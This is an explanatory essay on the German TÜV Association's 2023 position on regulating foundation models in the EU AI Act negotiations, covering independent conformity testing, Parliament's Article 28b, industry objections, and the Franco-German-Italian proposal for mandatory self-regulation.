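# The TÜV Association's position on foundation models and general-purpose AI in the 2023 AI Act negotiations

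## The TÜV Association and the AI Act before the 2023 negotiations

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021. By June 2023 the two institutions that have to pass EU laws, the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments, had each settled on its own version. The versions differed on whether the law should bind the makers of general models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, or only the companies that put such models to a particular use. The Commission's proposal had barely touched on this question. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, wanted the law to bind the makers. Its thinking comes from the much older laws that govern how lifts, medical devices and other products reach the European market.

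### The association and its members

Most Germans know TÜV from the periodic inspection of their car. An older, undated profile on the *Members* pages of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, lists five companies: TÜV SÜD, TÜV NORD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV Thüringen and TÜV Saarland. According to the profile, they carry out 10 million periodic vehicle inspections and around 1.4 million driving tests a year in Germany.

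Cars are only part of the business. TÜV Rheinland had revenue of €2.98 billion in 2025 and about 28,550 employees. Mobility made up 27% of that revenue, industrial services and cybersecurity 28.5%, and the products division 24.9%. Companies pay testers for the tests and certificates they need, so an obvious objection to what the association asked for is that a law making certificates compulsory also brings testers more customers.

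The TÜV-Verband is a registered association in Berlin that represents the testing companies in politics and helps them exchange technical experience, but does no testing itself. Its official tasks include helping to shape laws and technical standards. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2024) lists 13 members as of June 2022, 22 staff who lobby directly, and lobbying costs of about €1.56 million for 2022. The heads of TÜV SÜD, TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland sat on its board, and Joachim Bühler managed its daily business.

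### How a lift gets to market

European product law works in steps, as the rules for lifts show. The EU's Lifts Directive states what a finished lift must achieve. For instance, it must have devices that keep the car from falling freely if a component fails. Technical standards describe how to build such devices. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write the standards, working groups of interested parties draft them, and the Commission checks the result and publishes it as a "harmonised standard". A manufacturer can then use the standard to show that its lift meets the law.

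Before a product is sold, a conformity assessment shows whether it meets its legal requirements. For many products, the manufacturer does this alone by checking the product, compiling the documents and signing a declaration. This is called an internal assessment, or "Module A". For riskier products, the manufacturer has to bring in a notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a member state. TÜV companies do this work. The TÜV-Verband's *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022), a statement to the German parliament, cites lifts and medical devices as products for which EU law requires an outside assessment.

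The Commission's proposal for the AI Act followed the same plan and sorted AI systems by intended purpose. CMS Law-Now's *AI Act*, a law-firm briefing, explains that this is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system was "high-risk" if it was part of a product that already needed an independent test, or if it was intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the law, such as recruitment or remote biometric identification (for example, recognising faces in a crowd). Providers of high-risk systems had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

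The proposal resembled the law on lifts up to this point, but it differed in who did the checking. For almost every use in Annex III, the Commission proposed an internal assessment. Only biometric identification could require a notified body, and only if the provider had not applied harmonised standards. The Commission's reasoning, which the European Parliament (2023) later printed beside its own amendments, was that professional certifiers had experience in product safety but the risks of these AI systems were different in nature, so it was appropriate to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

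### What the association wanted before ChatGPT

On 26 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the digital affairs committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, held a hearing on the AI Act, and the TÜV Association answered the committee's 18 questions in writing. It argued that riskier AI systems should face stricter requirements, and that a notified body should examine every high-risk system, including those in public services, before it reaches the market. It asked legislators to remove the option for providers of high-risk systems to declare their own compliance.

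The TÜV Association gave several reasons for independent testing. Notified bodies neither develop nor use the systems they test, so they have no stake in the result, and the state supervises them. They also have to prove their competence regularly, whereas manufacturers, in the experience of the association's members, often lack the skills or equipment for a full examination. The association cited lifts and medical devices as precedents. It also argued that independent tests would help European companies sell AI, because customers would trust it.

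The precedent in EU product law is the strongest argument here, but it does not support everything the association wanted. In the same statement, the association complains that most consumer products containing AI, such as toys, need no independent test under existing law. Because EU product law requires notified bodies in only some fields, the precedent alone does not show that all high-risk AI should require them.

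The association and the Commission both started from the principle "more risk, stricter rules", but the Commission arrived at internal assessment, so the principle does not settle who should assess AI systems. Their real disagreement was over whether outside testers could test AI any better than its makers could. The association had evidence on this from other products but rather little from AI. It conceded that legislators and standards bodies needed to do more work to turn ethical principles into practical test methods, and it had set up a TÜV AI Lab to help develop future standards for testing safety-critical AI. But if nobody yet has good test methods, a provider's own declaration gives little assurance either.

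Two smaller points in the statement matter for the 2023 negotiations because they concern AI that changes or becomes part of other AI. The association wrote that the risk of combined AI systems does not simply follow from the risks of the parts, so an assessor should look at the whole. It also objected to a Council draft that dropped the repeat assessment of a system after a substantial change.

The association wrote nothing about general-purpose AI in these eleven pages. The committee had not asked about it, and few people outside Brussels were asking about it in September 2022.

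### Models without a single use

People often confuse AI models with the applications built on them. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a model, while ChatGPT is a chat application that OpenAI runs on models of this kind. A software firm might use GPT-4 to build a tool that ranks job applicants. That tool is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment, but the model is not on any list because it has no single purpose.

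The scheme from product law fails here because the AI Act tied its requirements to a system's intended purpose. Training data, for example, had to be representative of the people on whom the system would be used. OpenAI cannot know who those people are if its model may end up in a hospital, a school or a personnel department. The recruitment firm does know, but it did not choose the training data and cannot change them. A law that binds only the firm therefore gives it duties it cannot fully meet, while binding OpenAI for every conceivable use makes it guard against harms that may never occur.

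The institutions could not agree on a name for such models. Parliament used "foundation model" for an AI model that developers train on broad data at scale, design for generality of output, and can adapt to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This definition excluded simpler multi-purpose systems that cannot be adapted so widely. In *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*, a paper for the Bundestag, the law professor Hacker (2023) gave the text generator GPT-4 as an example of a foundation model and a program that can only tell humans from dogs in pictures as an example of a system that does not qualify.

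The Council preferred the term "general purpose AI system", which a French draft of May 2022 defined as a system that its provider intends for generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition or translation (Council of the EU, 2022). This definition could cover a simple translation program. Parliament instead used the term for a system that people can use in many applications it was not specifically designed for. Hacker found the term so vague that he wanted to abandon it. The final Act still uses "general-purpose AI" (GPAI), but for models, and the a GPAI model is roughly what Parliament in 2023 called a foundation model.

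Parliament used the narrower term "generative AI" for systems specifically intended to generate content such as complex text, images, audio or video. A foundation model can be used in a generative system like ChatGPT, but a company can also adapt one to a task such as sorting documents.

### Three texts on the table

By the summer of 2023 the negotiators had three texts in front of them.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 hardly mentioned the makers of general models. In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, the Commission asked suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate "as appropriate" with the companies that used them. The real duties fell on the provider of a high-risk system, which in the example is the recruitment firm.

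The Council went further in its position of 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. It kept a separate title on general-purpose AI systems that had first appeared in the French draft. The title was meant to extend requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems, but the Commission was to work out the details later in implementing acts, which are rules it adopts under powers the law gives it. In a preparatory draft, the Council of the EU (2022) told the Commission to take the specific features of the AI value chain into account. Bitkom (2022), the association of Germany's digital industry, objected that an administrative body should not decide such a central question, given what was at stake for companies. Bitkom was not neutral, since it opposed the Council's whole approach to general-purpose AI, but it was right on this point, because a model maker could not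 have learned its future duties from the text.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Parliament's version put the duties for model makers in the law itself, in a new Article 28b.

After that vote, the trilogue could begin. In a trilogue, representatives of Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate a common text, which Parliament and the Council must then both approve. The talks take place behind closed doors, and Bareis (2023) complained in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* that this favours lobbyists with the money and contacts to follow them. When Parliament voted, observers expected a final text before the end of the year, according to the National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023).

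### What Article 28b required

Article 28b applied to every provider of a foundation model, whether it sold the model on its own, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence. Before the model came onto the market, the provider had to:

- identify, reduce and mitigate the risks that it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, demonstrate this through design, testing and analysis, and document the risks that remained;
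- use only datasets under appropriate data governance, with checks on the suitability of the sources and on possible biases;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, openness to correction), safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life, and assess them with suitable methods;
- apply standards for saving energy and resources, once these existed, and make it possible to measure the model's consumption;
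- write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that companies further down the chain could meet their own duties;
- set up a quality management system, with some room to experiment;
- register the model in an EU database.

The provider also had to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years.

If the model was used for generative AI, its provider had three more duties. It had to meet the Act's transparency rules, so that people would know they were dealing with an AI. It had to train and design the model with adequate safeguards against content that breaks EU law. It also had to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its use of copyrighted training data.

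A neighbouring provision covered companies like the recruitment firm. If a company substantially modified a general-purpose system so that the system became high-risk, the company took over the duties of a high-risk provider. The original provider had to give that company documentation, technical access and other help.

Hacker, who commented on the committee draft in May, thought that Parliament was in effect treating every foundation model as high-risk. He argued that the first duty on the list made providers assess hypothetical risks, when they could manage real ones better in concrete uses. He wanted minimum standards for all models, but with risk assessment tied to particular applications. Parliament denied in a recital that its rules amounted to a high-risk classification. The risk assessment did resemble the one for high-risk systems, but Article 28b did not prescribe the formal conformity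 assessment required for those systems.

That last difference mattered most to the testing companies. The article named the involvement of independent experts only as an example of an appropriate method, although Hacker read it as requiring verification by them. Parliament gave notified bodies no role. It explained in another recital that expertise in conformity assessment for foundation models was lacking and that methods for third-party audits were still under development. For now, it relied on internal assessments, perhaps with help from independent evaluators.

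For high-risk systems, too, Parliament mostly kept the internal assessment that the Commission had proposed. It required assessment by a notified body for systems that infer personal characteristics or emotions from biometric data, and it called it "essential" to develop more capacity for outside assessment. The TÜV-Verband's members claimed to have much of the expertise that Parliament found missing. In July 2023, the association asked for independent tests of the most critical foundation models.

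## Binding duties for all models and independent tests for the riskiest

In *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023), a seven-page paper for the negotiators, the TÜV-Verband asked that the AI Act regulate foundation models directly. It wanted all providers of these models to meet basic requirements, and the riskiest models to also count as high-risk. It also wanted notified bodies to test any model that EU legislators consider highly critical. Most of the paper is about ordinary high-risk systems, and these requests appear in the last of its eight sections, which covers foundation models and generative AI in three paragraphs.

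The TÜV-Verband's three paragraphs leave a lot unspecified. Its demands are easier to judge alongside the much longer papers that two industry associations published that same month against broad duties on models.

### Regulating the model itself

The association argued that the law had to regulate foundation models directly if it was to last, because recent months had shown how fast they were developing and what risks they could pose. It therefore preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's.

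This shows that the law should deal with the risks of foundation models somehow, but not that the duties should fall on OpenAI as well as the recruitment firm that builds on its model. Parliament gave a better reason in recital 60g, which appears in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), a side-by-side table of the negotiating texts. Parliament pointed out that companies further down the chain have no control over how a foundation model is developed, and that this gives the model maker power over them.

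The Council's approach also had a weakness that the TÜV-Verband did not mention. According to Bitkom's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the provider of a general-purpose system could avoid the planned high-risk requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. The recruitment firm would then have to find another model or use this one against the provider's instructions.

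Bitkom, whose more than 2,200 members include almost all the big global technology companies, opposed any special rules for foundation models because it thought they broke with the principle of regulating by risk. In its view, the Commission's proposal already covered the dangerous cases, because the high-risk requirements apply as soon as someone uses a model for a high-risk purpose, and the model maker then has to supply the necessary information. Bitkom wanted to strengthen this flow of information. Its main objection to Article 28b was that a foundation model is a template for countless unforeseen applications, so its maker would find it "extremely costly and sometimes impossible" to anticipate and continuously analyse the risks.

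Bitkom therefore asked the negotiators to delete the duties on risk monitoring, bias, evaluation, energy use and illegal content, along with the duty to publish a summary of copyrighted training data. It would have kept the duties on technical documentation, instructions and quality management, as long as trade secrets were protected.

Bitkom was right that OpenAI cannot foresee every use of its models, but that argument doesn't justify many of the deletions Bitkom proposed. OpenAI can measure how often its model invents facts, whether the model associates certain names with certain jobs, and how much electricity training uses, without knowing anything about its customers or a particular recruitment tool. And if a model maker has no duty to evaluate its model, the documentation that Bitkom wanted to keep may contain little that helps the recruitment firm.

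The second industry paper, *Towards the finish line* (2023), comes from the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 start-ups, smaller companies and entrepreneurs. It quotes Jonas Andrulis, the head of the German model maker Aleph Alpha, who called Article 28b an "inappropriate upstream shift of responsibility". Andrulis argued that a provider cannot reduce risks, assess bias or prevent unlawful content without clearly understanding how its customers intend to use the model. The paper lists Hacker, who had made a similar point about risk assessment in May, among its contributors.

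The German AI Association also argued that the EU had not properly estimated the cost of duties for model makers, because the Commission's impact assessment had not covered them. It added that large American and Chinese companies could cope with any rules, and would even ask for more, because rules keep smaller competitors out. The TÜV-Verband did not answer either argument in its section on models, though it did suggest public funding to reduce compliance costs for smaller companies.

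However, the same paper gives a good example of why direct regulation might be needed. Sina Youn of super.AI, a company that extracts information from documents, partly with GPT-4, complained that it could only hope OpenAI would do what the law required, and never be sure when or how. Youn meant this as a warning about the AI Act, but super.AI depends on OpenAI with or without the Act. A law that bound only companies like super.AI would give them duties but no way to make OpenAI help.

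### Basic duties for all, the full set for some

The TÜV-Verband proposed to regulate models in two steps. In the first, every provider of a foundation model or generative model would have to meet basic requirements. The association did not list them but referred to Parliament's position, so Article 28b would have been the minimum. In the second, especially risky models would also count as high-risk and have to meet all the requirements of the AI Act. The association thought it sensible to classify models by risk because they have so many uses, but it insisted that the classification take full account of the risks from every field of use.

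It is not quite clear how many levels this makes. The association wrote of "especially risky" models when discussing the high-risk class and "highly critical" ones when discussing notified bodies. Elsewhere in the paper, it demanded that notified bodies certify every high-risk system. If that applied to models too, every model in the high-risk class would need an outside test, and the association would not have needed to single out the highly critical ones. *Making AI Regulation Ambitious and Future-Proof*, an undated article by Johannes Kröhnert, described only one upper group, highly critical models, which would have to meet all the requirements, including tests by notified bodies. This is probably what the association meant, since Kröhnert headed its Brussels office and was one of two authors and contacts named in the July paper.

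The bigger difficulty is that "all the requirements" were written for systems with an intended purpose, which a foundation model lacks. The German AI Association concluded that a model without such a purpose should not count as high-risk. In Article 28b, Parliament tried to write requirements that fit models. The TÜV-Verband's second step returned to the original requirements without explaining how to adapt them. In this respect, its plan for the riskiest models was rather close to the Council's approach, which it had just rejected, though the Council at least assigned the Commission to adapt the requirements.

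The association also didn't specify how to identify highly critical models. It wrote that the EU legislator, in practice Parliament and the Council, should decide, but it proposed no measure. Using the computing power spent on training would single out the largest models, even if hardly anyone uses them. If the measure were the number of people affected, a small model that thousands of hospitals rely on could rank first. A third option is to test models for dangerous abilities, but this requires test methods, which the association said were incomplete.

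Legislators needed a criterion for identifying the riskiest models, and somebody to apply it to each new model, because a list of models named in the law would have been out of date before the law applied. Parliament wanted providers to register the computing power, training time and benchmark results of their models, which would have provided some of the information for such a criterion.

The TÜV-Verband was more specific about ordinary AI systems. Parliament wanted to let providers of systems with uses listed in Annex III notify an authority that their system posed no significant risk. The association called this a possible back door and asked the Commission to define the critical uses more closely in delegated acts, which supplement a law. It did not propose the same for models, though it may have had something similar in mind.

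### Who is able to test a model

Parliament and the TÜV-Verband agreed that nobody had a complete method for testing foundation models, but they drew opposite conclusions. Parliament favored internal assessment partly because outside expertise and audit methods were lacking. In recital 60h, it also said that the AI industry was developing its own ways to assess models, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and that these partly served the purpose of an audit.

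The association replied:

1. There are no comprehensive test tools for foundation models yet, because there are no concrete legal requirements and standards to test against.
2. This is a problem for any assessment, including the provider's own.
3. So it is not a good enough reason to rely on internal assessment alone. The procedure should depend only on how risky the model is.
4. If legislators consider certain models highly critical, notified bodies should test them. Transition periods would give standards bodies and testers time to write the standards.

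The association's point about missing requirements is strong. An inspector can check whether a lift's safety device stops a falling car because the law and standards make clear what the device must do. Article 28b asked for "appropriate levels" of predictability and safety, so neither OpenAI nor a TÜV company could tell from it whether a model had passed.

But the association answered only half of Parliament's argument. It said Parliament's reason was that the testing bodies lacked expertise, and left out the methods that the industry was developing. Red-teaming can begin without a harmonised standard. The provider also has the training data, earlier versions of the model and the engineers who built it, so the lack of ready-made tools is a bigger problem for an outside tester than for the provider.

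The provider is still not the right judge of its own model. Its knowledge helps it find faults, but it loses money if a fault delays the release, so it has a reason to look less hard or to call the fault minor. An outside tester can be useful without knowing the model as well as its maker does. Under the draft Act's existing procedure for notified bodies, the tester examines the provider's documentation and tests, and runs its own tests if it is not satisfied. This would have been a better argument for the TÜV-Verband than the claim that everyone faces the same problem.

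TÜV AUSTRIA (2023), a testing company that had developed an AI certification procedure with research partners, described what a proper test requires in a November 2023 paper. The tester needs a precise definition of the intended use from which it can draw random cases, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and a statistically valid test on independent random samples.

This could work for a recruitment tool. Suppose the tester takes a random sample of 1,000 applications of the kind the tool will handle, and the tool misjudges 50 of them. The measured error rate *p* is 5%. With *n* = 1,000, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 1.4 percentage points. The tester can then compare the resulting range, roughly 3.6% to 6.4%, with the highest error rate allowed.

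A foundation model has no such set of cases. People will use it for job applications, poems, tax questions and things nobody has thought of yet, in unknown proportions, so an overall error rate has no clear meaning. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, published in October 2023, also calls for a precisely defined field of application, and ranks the statistical test above human oversight, logging and protection against attacks. On this view, the right thing to test is the recruitment tool, which is roughly what Bitkom and the German AI Association wanted.

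Testers can still examine a general model for particular weaknesses. On 19 July 2023 the AI Quality & Testing Hub (2023), a German organisation that offers AI audits and training, presented a test suite for large language models. The suite was based on HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, and covered factual correctness and robustness, which is roughly a model's ability to handle small changes in its input. Its list of models included GPT-3.5, Claude and Aleph Alpha's Luminous. So parts of a test existed in the month the association's paper appeared. They could show that one model makes more factual mistakes than another on a given set of questions, but they could not show that either model is safe to use in a hospital.

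Even the German AI Association was open to outside involvement in such tests. Its outline of acceptable rules for model makers includes benchmark tests "designed and supervised by a certification authority" and documented cybersecurity tests according to EU standards. This is less than a full conformity assessment by a notified body, but it shows that the industry's opposition to Article 28b did not extend to all outside checks.

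The weakest part of the TÜV-Verband's plan is its timetable. The German AI Association doubted that Europe could write and uniformly apply the standards for high-risk systems within the planned two years, and standards for foundation models were likely to be harder. Kröhnert wrote that standards organisations and testing bodies were already working on them. But the TÜV-Verband did not say how long the transition should last, or what should happen if it ended without usable standards. In that case, providers of critical models would have to either stay off the market or sell models that nobody had properly tested.

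A certificate would also become outdated quickly. The association supported Parliament's proposal to limit certificates to four years, because AI products have short lives and keep changing. Four years may be reasonable for a medical device, but foundation models can change faster. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT. The association's section on models did not address the important question of which changes to a foundation model would require a new test.

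### What testers would need to see

The TÜV-Verband wrote that notified bodies generally need comprehensive access to all data necessary for conformity assessment, such as source code and training and validation data. It complained that both the Council and Parliament had severely restricted this access. Under Parliament's text, for instance, a notified body could examine the trained model only on a reasoned request, after exhausting all other reasonable ways of checking the system. The association saw no justification for such limits because testing bodies already have strict duties to protect intellectual property and trade secrets.

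These remarks were about high-risk systems in general, but they would also apply to foundation models classified as high-risk. For such models, the source code is probably the least informative item on the list. It describes how the model is trained and run, but most of the model's behavior depends on billions of parameters learned from data. No tester can read all of that data, so a tester would need tools to search it, samples, records of how the provider selected it, and a lot of computing power.

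The access a tester needs depends on the requirement. The AI Quality & Testing Hub listed programming interfaces for its tests, through which a tester can send questions to a model and examine the answers without seeing its inner workings. That is enough to count factual errors, but not to check whether the provider examined its data sources for bias, as Article 28b required. The association would have had a stronger case for wide access if it had linked each kind of access to a requirement, especially as Bitkom wanted to protect trade secrets even in the written documentation.

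### The testers' own interest

If the law requires a test by a notified body, model makers have to pay for one, and the TÜV-Verband's members sell such tests. The association did not discuss this in its July paper, where it argued that only an independent test can rule out conflicts of interest on the provider's side.

This is a good answer to the question of whether providers should assess themselves, but it doesn't remove the testers' conflict of interest. Companies that need a certificate pay the tester, and a tester with a reputation for leniency could win more business. State supervision is supposed to prevent this. The association asked for uniform requirements and procedures for designating notified bodies, so that all would be equally competent. That would help against poor testers, but it would not remove the financial incentive to be lenient.

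The association may have asked for tests because they are profitable rather than because they are useful. Its motives don't determine whether its arguments are correct, but they are a reason to look for support from people who don't sell tests. In its recommendations for the trilogue, the German federation of consumer organisations, vzbv (2023), called for stronger possibilities for independent assessments of AI systems that could harm consumers, expressly including foundation models. This supports independent scrutiny in general, but it is weaker support for the TÜV-Verband's proposal that a provider must obtain a certificate from a notified body before it can sell a critical model.

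Kröhnert also cited the association's own survey, in which 86% of Germans favoured mandatory tests of the quality and safety of AI systems. The result does not show who respondents thought should do the testing, or whether they wanted models or applications tested.

The members' stake grew in October 2023, when TÜV companies founded the TÜV AI.Lab, a joint company with almost the same name as the association's earlier project on AI requirements and test standards. The new company could help fill the gap in methods that Parliament had cited as a reason for internal assessment. This also meant that TÜV companies were investing in AI testing before the EU had decided how much of it to require, and that they would help develop the methods they hoped to be paid to apply.

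## The case against self-regulation in November 2023

In the autumn of 2023 the negotiators seemed close to a deal that would have given the TÜV-Verband part of what it wanted. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) reports that after a trilogue on 24 October, Parliament was ready to give up uniform rules for all foundation models and accept stricter duties for the most powerful ones. Spain, which then chaired the Council, presented a draft on 5 November. It would have required all providers to supply technical documentation and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them, assess their systemic risks and meet auditing obligations. The draft resembled the association's July plan in outline, but its basic duties were much lighter.

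Five days later the talks stalled. France and Germany wanted the rules for foundation models withdrawn, arguing that they would hurt European companies such as the French start-up Mistral. That left Spain without a clear mandate to negotiate for the Council, as the news service Table.Media (2023) reported, and on 10 November Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting. *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, would have put the law's chances at 10% at most as they left the room, but was back to about 50% by the following Wednesday. The last trilogue of the year was due on 6 December, and European elections would follow in June 2024.

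### What the three governments proposed

About a week after the walkout, Germany, France and Italy set out their alternative in a joint paper, which Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* prints in full. The three governments argued that the AI Act should regulate the application of AI and not the technology, because the risks lie in the application. They were willing to regulate general-purpose AI systems, which they distinguished from the models inside them. For foundation models, they opposed "untested norms" and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime. They also rejected the two-tier approach, which would have placed extra duties on the most powerful models.

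Under this plan, every developer of a foundation model would have to publish a model card, a document that describes how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments gave examples of what model cards already contained: the number of parameters, the intended use, possible limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. The content would follow "best practices within the developer community". An AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and check the model cards.

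Suppose OpenAI published a model card without any results on bias, and the recruitment firm that builds on its model noticed. The joint paper envisaged roughly this sequence:

1. The firm reports the omission to the governance body, which makes the suspected violation public.
2. OpenAI faces no sanction, because none would apply during an observation period. The governments did not say how long this would be.
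3. If companies keep reporting breaches of the transparency requirements and developers do not correct them, someone analyses the failures and carries out an impact assessment.
4. After that, the EU could set up a system of sanctions.

The recruitment firm would probably have finished hiring long before step 4. It would also have to report a supplier it depends on, which some small companies won't want to do.

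The possible sanctions also covered only transparency. If OpenAI had published terrible results on bias, it would have met the transparency requirements. The governments wanted the codes to protect models against abuse too, but they proposed no sanctions for developers that failed to provide this protection.

### What "mandatory self-regulation" could mean

"Mandatory self-regulation" sounds like a contradiction, and the three governments only partly resolved it in their joint paper. They called the publication of model cards "the mandatory element of this self-regulation". The law professor Schwartmann (2023), in slides for a talk that December, took this to mean a legal duty to provide model cards, combined with a code of conduct and checks on whether companies follow it. Schwartmann listed "no regulation" as a separate option and illustrated it with the argument that the maker of a hammer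 is not responsible for a murder committed with it.

This is probably the best reading, but the governments did not say where the legal duty would be set out, or what would happen to a developer that published no model card. They also cited Article 69 of the draft AI Act, which dealt with voluntary codes, as a template. So one could also read the proposal as a code that governments expect companies to follow, with the threat of a law if they don't.

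Parliament and the Council decide what a legal duty such as those in Parliament's Article 28b requires, whereas developers would have had a large say in the code. A legal duty also binds companies whether or not they agree with it, and an authority can enforce it from the day it applies, without first having to show that the whole industry has failed to behave.

Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement, and described the proposal as lofty ethical principles with no external check. This goes a little too far, because the governance body might have checked the model cards, and a company can lose customers when a suspicion about it is published, especially if it sells to hospitals or banks. But the governments committed to very little of this, and the sanctions depended on a later decision that they might never have made.

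The objection to untested norms deserves more sympathy, since the TÜV-Verband had conceded that complete tests for foundation models did not exist yet. But it wanted the duty in the law first and the standards afterwards, while the three governments wanted to wait to see whether the duty was necessary. Their approach avoids bad rules, but it gives developers and testers less reason to work out good ones, because nobody knows whether the EU will ever require them.

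### Bühler's reply

Joachim Bühler, the association's managing director, responded in late November in a dpa story on ChatGPT's first anniversary. The German news site Aussiedlerbote carried it as *One year of ChatGPT*. Bühler warned against leaving the models largely unregulated and creating a legal framework only for specific applications. According to the story, economics minister Robert Habeck had advocated this approach at the German government's digital summit in Jena on 20 and 21 November. Bühler said that the EU must not give up its pioneering role in creating a framework for safe and trustworthy AI, and that basic transparency duties for the models were needed "as a minimum requirement".

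Habeck worried that Europe would regulate itself out of the market. dpa's *Germany's Habeck urges sensible AI rules ahead of digital summit* (2023) reports that, in a podcast released on the first morning of the summit, he warned that the EU could end up with "the best traffic regulations - but no traffic on the road". In Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), Volker Wissing, the digital minister, similarly said that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to play in the top league.

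The argument about Europe's pioneering role is a weak answer to this. It shows at most that the EU should have good rules for AI, and Habeck and Wissing would have agreed, since they wanted to keep the rules for applications. The association had made a better argument in July, when it pointed to the risks of the models themselves.

Bühler's minimum was also close to what the three governments had offered, since they too wanted model makers to publish information and called this mandatory. If "basic transparency obligations" meant something like a model card, the two sides still disagreed about whether the law should contain the duty and whether an authority could enforce it from the start. That difference matters a lot to the recruitment firm, but it is much smaller than the one in July, when the association wanted all of Article 28b as a minimum and outside tests for the riskiest models.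 Article 28b would have made OpenAI reduce foreseeable risks and check its training data, while a transparency duty would only make it report what it had done.

The dpa story does not mention independent tests, but this does not show that the association had given up these demands. The story was a short item mostly about how people use ChatGPT, and the association may well have wanted more than the minimum it asked for. No statement by the association withdraws the July plan.

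The association also called on the EU to pass the AI Act quickly, in an undated press release titled *Große Mehrheit fordert gesetzliche Vorgaben für sichere KI* ("large majority demands legal requirements for safe AI"). In November 2023, quick passage was hard to combine with strict rules for models, because the dispute over models threatened to delay the law.

### What the surveys can show

Bühler backed the call for regulation with a survey. The polling company Forsa had asked 1,008 people aged 16 and over in Germany on the association's behalf, and found that:

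- 37% had used ChatGPT, 14 percentage points more than in April;
- 56% had no confidence in the results of generative AI;
- 83% thought there should be legal requirements for the safe use of AI.

The numbers look sound. If the sample was random, the 83% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. Bitkom polled 1,004 people by telephone for *Ein Jahr ChatGPT* and also found that about one in three had tried an AI chatbot.

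The 83% agreed that there should be legal requirements for the safe use of AI, but so did almost everyone in the November 2023 debate, including the three governments and Bitkom. A respondent who wanted strict rules for the recruitment firm and none for OpenAI would have been counted in the 83%, as would one who wanted TÜV to inspect OpenAI. Taken literally, the word "use" fits the governments' position better than the association's, though few respondents probably thought about it that way.

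An earlier survey for the association has the same problem. Statista's *Opinions on the legal framework of the use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) records that in May 2023, 91% totally or mostly agreed that lawmakers should create a legal framework for the safe use of AI, and 83% wanted EU rules to reflect European values. The introduction to the question mentioned generative AI, so these respondents were at least thinking of tools like ChatGPT, but the statement did not distinguish the maker of a model from the company that uses it. The fall from 91% to 83% does not show that support for regulation was shrinking, because the reported statements differ.

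People can also easily agree with a statement about safety that mentions no costs. In IU's *ChatGPT & Co in der Diskussion*, a survey by a private university, only 55.1% of respondents agreed with a more demanding statement, that it was very important to have tight rules for the "development and application" of ChatGPT and similar tools. The samples differ, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but the gap suggests that support for "safe use" overstates support for strict regulation. The IU survey did mention development, but in the same statement as application, so it cannot separate views on the two either.

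The most relevant finding may be that 56% distrusted the results of generative AI, since a model that produces false information can do so in every application built on it. But legislators could not infer from this distrust whom to regulate. A survey on that question would have had to explain the difference between a model and an application, and then ask whether the law should bind the maker, the user or both.

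### The best case for the joint paper

Bitkom and the German AI Association made a more careful case for the three governments' approach than the ministers did. In Bitkom's statement of 23 November, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), its president Ralf Wintergerst argued that a tiered system would regulate models by size, and that size does not measure risk. He also noted that the EU's data protection law still caused legal uncertainty after five years, and asked for thoroughness before speed.

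On 5 December, in Bitkom's *Europa vor entscheidender Weichenstellung bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), Wintergerst added that models were developing so fast that fixed rules in the AI Act would soon be out of date. He said companies, researchers and civil society could write standards together and update them as needed. These standards could be very specific, for example on technical documentation or safety, so he argued that mandatory self-regulation did not mean having no rules.

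Bitkom's point about size is a good one, and some of its opponents agreed with it. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for oversight of automated systems, published the op-ed *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023). It criticises Spain's draft for treating the amount of training data and "above average" capabilities as signs of danger, since someone with bad intentions can do a lot of harm with an average model. The criticism also applies to the TÜV-Verband, which wanted stricter duties for "highly critical" models but had proposed no way to identify them. But it is an objection to having two tiers, and Parliament's June text bound every provider without using tiers. One can therefore accept Bitkom's point about size and still want binding rules.

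The law could state only the duty, such as testing for bias, and leave the method to standards or a code, as it does for lifts. Experts can revise these without a new law, which weakens the argument from speed. Bitkom's collaborative standards would then serve the purpose it intended, and an authority could still act against a company that ignored them.

Bitkom also described a more open process than the governments did. The joint paper bases the content of model cards on best practice among developers, with possible help from the governance body, and does not mention civil society.

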